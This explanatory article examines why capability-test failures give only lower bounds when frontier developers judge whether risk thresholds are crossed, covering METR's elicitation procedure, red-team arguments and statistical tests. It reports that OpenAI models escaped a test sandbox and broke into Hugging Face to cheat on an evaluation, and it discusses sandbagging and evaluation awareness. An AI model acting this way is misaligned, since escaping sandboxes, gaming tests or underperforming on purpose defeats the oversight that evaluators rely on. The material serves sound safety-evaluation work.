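# Capability evaluation results as lower bounds when deciding whether an AI risk threshold is crossed

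## How a capability test is used to decide whether a threshold is crossed

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They check, for example, whether the model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. They then use the results to decide who may use the model, which requests it should refuse, and how well to protect the files that contain it. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published their rules for these decisions in documents called safety frameworks.

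The rules require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability. The threshold describes what a model could do, or could help a person do, and it applies whether or not anyone has yet used the model that way.

### One threshold in detail

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels: High, for models that would significantly worsen an existing kind of threat, and Critical, for models that would create an unprecedented one. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

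A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened, critical systems in real use, without human intervention. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately made it difficult to attack. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user supplies only a broad goal. This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeated both conditions in September 2026, although the company had said the month before that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

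At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the measures for Astra, the first model it rated Critical: stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, monitoring of all its actions and written reasoning, and behavioural tests it had to pass before staff could use it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI later gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. Finding that a model has crossed a threshold therefore delays the developer's work and reduces its customers. If the developer wrongly concludes that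 a model has not crossed, a dangerous model remains under the lighter rules.

### From the threshold to a finding

Evaluators test for such a threshold through a chain of substitutes, because a direct test would mean letting a model attack a real power grid or hospital.

Deciding whether a threshold is crossed starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause which harm, by what route, and where along that route an AI model would help. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a novice, a trained expert and a state laboratory start with different resources, so the same model helps each of them by a different amount.

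Next they choose proxy tasks, which are safe and measurable substitutes for the harmful act. A common one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent.

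A proxy test may not closely reflect the harm it stands in for. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. An evaluator who had only the written test would have placed such models closer to the threshold than the laboratory result supports. OpenAI allows for this by running two kinds of evaluation. For its automated tests, it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the real threshold. It can then order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, to check whether the model has the capability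 the automated scores suggest.

Evaluators then try to bring out the model's best performance on the test, a step called elicitation. Similarly, a coach who wants to know how high an athlete can jump lets her warm up, gives her proper shoes and takes the best of several attempts. For an AI model, much of this work involves reducing refusals and providing tools and enough computing power.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a tester who asks the public version to hack a server may learn only that it refuses, not whether it could do it. To measure what the model can do, developers can test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without such refusals.

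A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. With these, the model can act as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step instead of answering a single question.

The token budget is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model may read and write on one task, including its own reasoning, before the test stops it. A model that could solve the task may run out of tokens before it finishes, just as an exam candidate who knows the answer may run out of time.

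OpenAI says it aims to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI. It therefore tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best scaffolds available at the time and a version that almost never refuses. If it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its testers would also have to try fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because outsiders could then do the same.

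Evaluators have to choose how to score a capability test. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular reports that in its tests Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one set at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on another set. A model that succeeds at a challenge in one of ten attempts has solved it by the first measure but gets only a tenth of the credit by the second. If an attacker can easily retry, the first measure probably reflects the danger better.

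Evaluators first infer the model's ability at the proxy task from its score, then infer from that ability whether the model has reached the threshold. If the harmful act requires the ability to do the proxy task, a model that truly cannot do the task is below the threshold, but a model that can do it may still lack something else that the harm requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion document published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices fit new laws, likewise states that a model can pass some of OpenAI's tests without having reached the threshold.

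In the last step, an internal body judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group receives the scores in a Capabilities Report and weighs them with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It can then find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may find that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

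In practice, developers also report a "cannot rule out" finding, meaning that their evidence does not exclude the possibility that the model has reached the threshold. A developer that reports this finding usually applies the stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### Why a failure proves less than a success

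If a model breaks into the practice system and brings back the hidden text, it can do that task with those tools and that budget. No number of later failures will undo the result. Evaluators do have to make sure that the success was real. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have met the answers in its training data, and it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Models can cheat as well. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. (That was, admittedly, a fair demonstration of hacking in its own right.)

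A failure is harder to interpret than a success. In a hypothetical test, evaluators put an agent on an isolated machine next to a small web server with one hidden flaw. The agent has up to 200,000 tokens to find the flaw, write an exploit and read out a secret code stored on the server. Five agents try, and all score zero.

- One agent reads the server's code from end to end, never notices the flaw, and spends its budget guessing passwords. Its evaluators rerun it with better tools, more tokens and clearer instructions, and it still does not see the flaw. This looks like real inability.
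- Another replies that it cannot help with attacks on computer systems and stops there.
- A third writes a correct exploit that needs thirty seconds to run, but a fault in the scaffold cuts every command off after ten.
- A fourth finds the flaw after 150,000 tokens and is halfway through the exploit when the budget runs out.
- The last agent had instructions to "assess the security of this server". It writes a tidy report that describes the flaw accurately, and it never tries to read the code, because nobody told it to.

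Only the first of these zeros gives much reason to think that the agent lacks the skill. The evaluators could rerun the other four with a helpful-only version, a repaired scaffold, a larger budget or a better prompt, and some or all might pass. They have to read the record of each run to know which change to make, because every run scored zero. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts failures by cause for this reason. Even the first agent might have found the flaw with a tool that its evaluators did not think to provide.

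These causes occur in real testing. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, so a test of the ordinary version's hacking skill would mostly measure refusals. Nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. A model may also sandbag, which means performing worse under test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research because it would undermine the tests.

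Failing a test is evidence that an agent lacks a skill, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test detects the skill in agents that have it. Suppose 100 of 200 agents have a skill, and no agent can pass the test without it. If the test brings out the skill in 60 of the 100 agents that have it, 140 agents fail, and 40 of those, or about 29%, have the skill. If it brings out the skill in 95, only 105 fail, and 5 of those, or just under 5%, have the skill. Evaluators seldom know the detection rate for a new model, because measuring it would require another way of telling which models have the skill. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, described another limit, that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings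 of the test.

A test result gives a lower bound on a model's ability, meaning that the model can do at least this well, but a "not crossed" finding needs an upper bound, a level that the model does not exceed. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Yet it also lets its Safety Advisory Group find that a threshold has not been crossed when the automated scores are low enough.

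People who accept the asymmetry draw three conclusions from it. Some hold that thorough testing can rule a threshold out. In their view, a failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability if evaluators have removed its refusals, repaired its tools, raised its budget and left a margin for what they have missed. Others hold that testing cannot show a dangerous ability to be absent, because nobody can list every prompt, tool and technique that a determined user might try. A third group expects that doubt will often remain and places the burden of it on the developer, who should act as though the model has crossed any threshold that cannot be ruled out. A developer can hold parts of all three views. In one section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI states that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound, and that it has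 treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

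## The case that thorough testing can rule a threshold out

People who rely on negative results argue that testers can miss some of what a model can do, as long as attackers would miss at least as much. A capability threshold concerns harm by particular people, such as a novice with basic laboratory training or a small criminal group, whose skill, time and money are limited. If testers with more of all three cannot get the dangerous performance out of a model, these attackers probably cannot either.

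To make this case, a developer has to show that its testers searched hard and that no relevant attacker could search harder.

### METR's procedure for a thorough search

In its 2024 guidelines for elicitation, METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without requiring evaluators to make all of those improvements themselves. It gave three reasons for not testing the model exactly as it stands. A thief or an employee of the developer could fine-tune the model. Users of a widely released model will try many prompts and tools, with results that evaluators cannot easily predict. A developer could also adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

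The evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and work towards a goal. They give it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, this lets the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer, see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context window. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

They then work with two sets of tasks. On the development set, they study why the agent fails and change it to overcome those failures. They hold back the test set until they have finished, so that the final score comes from tasks to which nobody has tuned the agent. METR sorts the failures into three classes:

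- A spurious failure has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability. A little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on practically any task. Refusals and crashes belong here, and so does an agent that hands in an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unspent.
- A real failure has no obvious remedy. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, for example, or struggle to use something it read earlier. Better tools might help, but the evaluators cannot tell in advance.
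- A tradeoff is a failure that evaluators could easily correct on one kind of task, at the risk of causing failures on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, yet on a different task the same caution may save it from a fatal mistake.

Evaluators can stop work on the development set once they have fixed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can also stop after dealing with the five most important causes.

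The label matters because it determines whether a failure counts. For failures that come from a model's habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, training can probably remove the habit, but misjudging difficulty in both directions is a deeper problem.

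On the test set, the evaluators correct every spurious failure. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, work around the problem and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. For each type of tradeoff, the evaluators either treat it as spurious or accept the failures that remain after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set. An outside reviewer can use the records of the runs to check how the evaluators classified the failures.

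### One task worked through

Suppose the test set includes the small web server from earlier, with its one hidden flaw. The evaluators run an agent on it ten times. The agent retrieves the secret code in two runs and fails in the other eight.

| Failed runs | What happened | Class | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent refused to attack a computer system | Spurious | Rerun with a helpful-only model |
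| 1 | The scaffold cut off a correct exploit after ten seconds | Spurious | Repair the scaffold and rerun |
| 2 | The agent found the flaw, then spent its remaining tokens rechecking its work | Tradeoff | Patch over the failure, or let it stand if they have already tried to fix it on the development set |
| 3 | The agent read all the code and never noticed the flaw | Real | Let it stand |

The raw score is 20%. If two of the three spurious failures turn into successes when the evaluators rerun them, the score rises to 40%. If the evaluators also prompt the two overcautious agents to stop rechecking, and both then finish, the score reaches 60%. If they instead skip the reruns and count every spurious failure and tradeoff as a success, the score is 70%. All of these are legitimate under METR's guidelines. A developer that wants to show that a model falls short of a threshold should prefer the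 highest figure, because overestimating the model's capability is safer than underestimating it.

The three runs in which the agent never noticed the flaw remain failures whichever option the evaluators choose. A "not crossed" finding would rest on runs like these, so they deserve the closest reading. If the scaffold had shown the agent only the first half of each file, for example, these failures would be spurious too.

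### Checks and the closing declaration

METR lists several warning signs that should make evaluators doubt a score. An agent should almost always succeed on the easiest tasks and almost never on the hardest, so many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while a few successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. Scores that vary widely on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks. METR treats a substantial drop in the total score after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as evidence of gaming.

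Some of the checks concern scores that are too high. If a model has memorised a solution from its training data, the evaluators should exclude the task. But METR first asks them for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution. A surprisingly good score is not enough, since a developer could otherwise dismiss any unwelcome success as memorisation.

The evaluators also try the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score looks reasonable. They then write a report that explains every test run with less than a perfect score. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough.

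In the first declaration, the evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably yield large gains within a week. METR accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that does. METR would ideally have another team test the declarations afterwards by trying to beat the score.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the classes of failure behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". METR labels the material in *Resources*, the collection that includes the guidelines, version 0.1 and estimates that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. Even then, according to the same page, the score will be too low if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure or if evaluators mistake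 a spurious failure for a real one, and too high if they excuse real failures as spurious.

### Testers who can outdo the attacker

METR's declarations establish that competent people made a serious effort. Whether that is enough depends on who else might make one. Joshua Clymer compares these efforts in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025). He defines a capability evaluation as one meant to produce an upper bound on some measure of risk in a particular deployment (the setting in which people use the model, including its tools and safeguards). Such an evaluation typically has four steps.

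1. The developer specifies a risk metric. One example is the number of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. It constructs a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it. In the research that Clymer uses as his example, models had to slip backdoors into programming exercises while a monitor watched for them.
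3. It elicits the model's best performance on the proxy task. In the backdoor study a red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, prompted the models to carry out promising attacks.
4. It extrapolates from the proxy task to the risk metric. The researchers used statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors a model might insert in real use.

The upper bound depends on the third step. The developer cannot test the model with real attackers, so it uses a red team that is at least as dangerous instead. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They likely outnumber all lone terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. If this team cannot get a model to help with a weapon, a lone terrorist is unlikely to succeed.

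A hundred contractors testing a model forty hours a week for four weeks put in 16,000 hours, about eight times the 2,000 that one attacker puts in working full time for a year. A red team inside the company usually also has better access, because it can use a helpful-only model, while an outsider has to get past the refusals.

The same arithmetic works against the developer when the public is included. Ten thousand users who spend two hours each put in 20,000 hours, and one of them may publish a scaffold that the terrorist can copy. Clymer concedes that no red team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but he argues that the red team can read the same publications as the terrorist and so stay ahead of him. However, the red team has to run the test again to benefit from a new method.

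This is why Clymer limits the argument to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its environment changes. Real deployments change, so he proposes treating them as a series of fixed periods. The developer tests under slightly more dangerous conditions than the current ones, and repeats the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. The developer can also forecast these improvements and watch for them.

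Periodic testing protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result, which requires the model to stay secure on the developer's servers. A company cannot take back weights it has published, so its red team would have to outdo everything the research community might invent in the following years. Clymer thinks a developer probably cannot assemble such a team. His argument therefore gives little support to a "not crossed" finding for an open-weight model, unless the model is so weak that even large later gains would leave it harmless.

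The bound also covers only the attackers in the threat model. A team that outperforms lone terrorists may be less capable than a state intelligence service. Anthropic recognised a similar limit in its safeguard testing, which had relied partly on paying outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding such weaknesses in-house at least as well as all its hundreds of outside participants combined, partly to prepare for state-sponsored attackers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October with an automated system, which it had compared with the outsiders' attacks on its filters for biological weapons. The exercise tested safeguards, so it doesn't bound what a model can do, but it does show that a developer can measure whether its red team outperforms a given group of outsiders.

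### When the model itself holds back

Even a strong red team will get a misleading result if the model itself underperforms. Clymer therefore asks for a second argument, about the model rather than the people who use it, in which the developer lists the ways the model might underperform. It might sandbag, keep some aversion to harmful tasks even after training to be helpful-only, or imitate how a person would do the task when another approach would suit the model better.

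Training a helpful-only model removes much of this problem, because an aversion to harm that affects the test will usually appear in training too, where the developer can correct it. But a model might sandbag on only a handful of important tests, and ordinary training would then rarely affect the behaviour. In that case, the developer has to either argue that sandbagging is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself.

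Fine-tuning recovers a withheld capability if the model also holds back on the training tasks and the training rewards it for doing better. The first condition can fail when there are few tasks. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model could hold back on just one that happens to fall in the test half. The second fails when human graders don't recognise a better performance as better. Researchers have tested whether elicitation methods can recover a known skill from models they had deliberately trained to withhold it.

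Clymer thought in 2025 that models at the time were not capable enough to sandbag in a targeted way. That judgement has to be reassessed for each new generation of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Safety margins and easier tests

A developer can tolerate some error in its elicitation if it acts at a test score well below the one it believes to be dangerous. The gap between the two scores is the safety margin. Suppose a model that can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks could do serious harm. The developer estimates that better elicitation would raise its model's score by up to 15 percentage points, and that new scaffolds could add another 10 before the next test. It should then apply the stronger safeguards when the model scores 45%.

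Suppose the developer was badly wrong and better elicitation would add 30 points. A model that scored 20% could reach 60% before the next test, which is still below the dangerous level, while one that scored 44% could reach 84%, which is above it. The developer would have left both under the lighter rules and been right only about the first. Negative results are therefore most trustworthy for models that score far below the threshold.

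A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team used this reasoning in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The company had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The commenter corrected this, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

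To choose a margin, the developer must estimate how much capability its tests miss and how much later work will add. Past experience gives some guidance. METR measured how much its own improvements raised the scores of agents built on GPT-4 so that others could make rough predictions. Critics object that past gains don't limit how much undiscovered techniques could add. Supporters of testing can answer that the margin only has to last until the next test, as long as the developer can still restrict the model.

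Developers can add a further safety margin by making the test easier than the harmful task. An attacker breaking into a hardened system may have to find an unknown flaw in a very large program. Evaluators could instead give the model a short program, point out the function that contains the flaw, and ask only for the exploit. If a well-elicited model fails this test, it is probably far from being able to carry out the full attack. That may also be true of a model that passes, so a pass triggers harder and more expensive tests. OpenAI's indicative thresholds use the same principle.

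Failing an easy test can rule out a threshold only if the test measures a skill that the harm requires. A model that is poor at writing exploits, for example, might still break into a company by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra did so well on ExploitBench and on one of Irregular's sets that a developer could not have used either result to place it below a threshold.

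### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit themselves to

OpenAI's rules contain most of this argument. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded from test results that o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI launched under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, were below the High level in all three of the framework's areas. Under the framework, if a model holds back in testing, OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or work from "a conservative upper bound" of the results on which the model did not sandbag.

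Under the framework, testing is repeated, but not on a fixed schedule. OpenAI tests a model again if it changes the deployment so much that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies, such as by letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. The company also follows outside progress in elicitation and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but gives no figure for them. It records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop holding. It may run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to believe the risks have changed. Every six months, it decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It can leave the report as it is if the model's capabilities have not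 materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

Such a review meets Clymer's condition only if it includes new elicitation with the latest tools. Better scaffolds can make a model more dangerous even if its weights stay the same, and a company that only checks whether it has changed the model would miss this.

OpenAI was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* when it announced the revision in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's upcoming models called for a broader approach. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A negative test result would be one piece of evidence in such an argument, alongside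 the reasons for trusting the result.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for external review and for regular Risk Reports, in which the company sets out its assessment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the first policy in this series, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the greater transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In the August report, Anthropic begins its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is a probabilistic upper bound on ability, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

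## The case that testing cannot show a capability is absent

Critics doubt that testing can give a developer an upper bound on a model's ability. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argue this in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that a success proves an ability, but regard a failure, on its own, as weak evidence that the ability is missing. In their view, more thorough testing cannot change this as long as evaluators judge a model only by its observed behaviour.

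### No way to tell when the search is complete

To set an upper bound, evaluators would have to know they had found everything the model can do. METR's closing declaration does not establish this, because it covers only the improvements the evaluators know about. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation is complete. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model can turn a failure into a success. Project Naptime's new scaffold, for example, multiplied a model's score on a hacking test without any change to the model itself.

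Models can also gain skills through in-context learning, which is learning from material in the prompt or from earlier steps of a task, without any change to the model's weights. For example, an agent that can find software flaws and move through a network, but cannot write exploits for an unusual kind of processor, would fail a test of the full attack. In real use, it might find the processor's manual, work through a few examples and learn the missing skill in an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart argue that even a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task could learn what it lacks this way. Their argument makes narrow failures hard to interpret, but it is weaker for a model that is far from succeeding at any of the components.

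They also doubt that proxy tasks carry over to real attacks. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test correctly, evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from that set and may have options that the test ruled out. Evaluators also cannot test for a danger they have not thought of. For example, a language model that was also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts have missed.

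### Warning signs that may come too late

Developers also use today's tests to judge whether it is safe to build the next model. They look for precursor skills, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, they assume they can continue for a while before testing again.

This works only if the precursor exists, evaluators can measure it, and they notice it in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the plan could fail. The dangerous skill may follow the precursor by less than the time between two tests, or both may appear together because they have a common cause. For instance, a developer might treat simple exploits as the precursor to attacks on hardened systems, then adopt a training method that improves both at once.

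Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this kind of delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume an AI system never passes a test above its true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passed, so it can be too low but never too high. The chance of missing a crossed threshold then depends on how sensitive the tests are and how far past the threshold the system is. If the sensitivity is a constant 2 per unit of the scale, the chance of a miss is e^(−2d) when the system is d units past the threshold. That is 37% at half a unit and 5% at one and a half units. These figures only illustrate the formula, since Bova and colleagues consider the real sensitivity difficult to measure.

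### Misuse and autonomous action

In misuse, a person uses the model to do harm, so only the abilities that people can draw out of the model matter. Barnett and Thiergart therefore concede that evaluators can assess this risk "in principle", provided that they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Clymer's red team of 100 contractors is an attempt to meet this condition.

They doubt that developers met it in 2024. They thought it extremely likely that evaluations at the time overlooked important routes to harm or drew out too little of the models' ability. Like Clymer, they think evaluators lose their advantage if attackers get the weights. States are a further problem because their abilities are secret, so evaluators cannot know what they have to outdo. A state may not bother with a model that can do only what its own experts already can, but it might invest heavily in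 one that offers a new kind of attack or makes an existing one much cheaper.

The concession does not extend to a misaligned model that acts on its own. Such a model could use any ability it has, including one that no tester ever found. Outperforming human attackers is then no help, because the evaluators would have to match the model's own skill at using its abilities. If the model also sandbags, fine-tuning may not recover the hidden skill, because nobody has examples of a kind of attack that humans have not yet discovered. (This objection is weaker where a computer can check the result, since a developer can reward any exploit that works without having seen one like it before.)

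Timing also matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A developer that finds a dangerous skill after training can still prevent most misuse by not releasing the model, if the weights are secure. But a misaligned model could do harm before release, during training or while the company's staff are using it.

### A proof that depends on cooperation

In an October 2026 preprint, *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran gives a more formal argument for the same conclusion. He describes each model and each evaluator by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look identical to it form one group, and the set of groups is its partition. A model with a finer partition draws more distinctions.

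One of Mahran's examples is a grader who reads only the final digit of a worked solution. A model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 has to treat the two alike, so the grader will catch the error when both digits come up. But the grader cannot tell whether the model also follows the reasoning that led to the digit. Tests of this sort can show that a model draws at least the distinctions they check, but not how many more it draws.

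Mahran's general result is that behavioural tests can establish that a model draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. A model cooperates if it passes whenever the distinctions it draws allow it to. He concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

The proof assumes that a model's output depends on its input only through what the model perceives, that the model carries no memory from one test item to the next, and that its distinctions have no borderline cases. It also assumes that the evaluator tries every input and that every input has at least one acceptable reply. Finally, it assumes that the model has accurate information about how its evaluator perceives things and can compute the reply it needs. Mahran leaves open whether the result extends to graded perception,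 and he does not claim that any real model would behave this way.

The theorem has two further limits that matter to developers. It is about the distinctions a model draws, so it shows little about how skilled the model is. A model must draw the right distinctions to do a task, but that is not enough, just as a person may recognise a sound proof without being able to write one. The theorem also applies to a fixed model. Fine-tuning produces a different one, so developers can still use Clymer's proposal to train the model on the dangerous task.

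Mahran gives a different reason from Barnett and Thiergart for why a negative result may miss a capability. Evaluators may not have asked in the right way, which can happen even when the model cooperates fully. Or the model may not have cooperated, in which case harder questions may not help. A developer who wants an upper bound on the model's capabilities needs to address both possibilities.

### The statistical reply

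In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi take a statistical approach. They ask whether a model's success rate per attempt, p, is below a chosen limit, p0. A finite test can answer this question, which is narrower than whether the model can ever do something.

This is a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators start by supposing that the model is at least as capable as the limit, and reject this only if the results would then be very surprising. Suppose that they run the model n times, that the runs are independent, and that every run fails. If the true rate is p0, each run fails with probability 1 − p0, so all n fail with probability (1 − p0)^n. At any higher rate, the probability is lower still. By convention, statisticians often accept a 5% chance of being wrong, so the evaluators can conclude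 that p is below p0 when

(1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 5%, the model has to fail 59 times in a row, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051 and 0.95^59 is about 0.049. For a limit of 1%, it has to fail 299 times. After n failures in n runs, the highest rate consistent with the results is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a standard result that appears in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). Ten failures in ten runs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 26%. For larger n, the highest rate is close to 3/n.

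A success rate of 1% can matter because an attacker can often try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
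| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an attacker's overall chance is below 5%, evaluators need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker might make. This is manageable for short exercises that a computer can score, but much harder for a task that takes an agent several days or a laboratory study with human participants. But real attackers cannot always retry freely, because a failed break-in may alert the people who run the system.

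### Fewer runs and more capabilities

In the 59-run test, a single success prevents the evaluators from clearing the model. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well under the 5% limit, will succeed at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time. To clear such a model 95% of the time, the evaluators would have to plan 181 runs and allow up to four successes.

A sequential test can reach the same decision sooner because the evaluators check the results after every run. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It tracks a ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are under one success rate than under another. If the rates are 1% and 5%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. To keep both kinds of error near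 5%, the evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches 19 and stop without clearing it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

A model that never succeeds reaches 19 after 72 runs. If it succeeds once, it needs 112 runs. Two successes in the first eight runs end the test without clearing the model. A model with a true rate of 1% needs roughly 110 runs on average, compared with 181 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% in the number of runs when the capability is absent.

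The evaluators must choose these stopping rules in advance. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, an analyst who applies an ordinary 5% cutoff every time they look at the data will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A developer could abuse the 59-run test by restarting the count after each success. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, about one count in twenty would reach 59 failures in a row.

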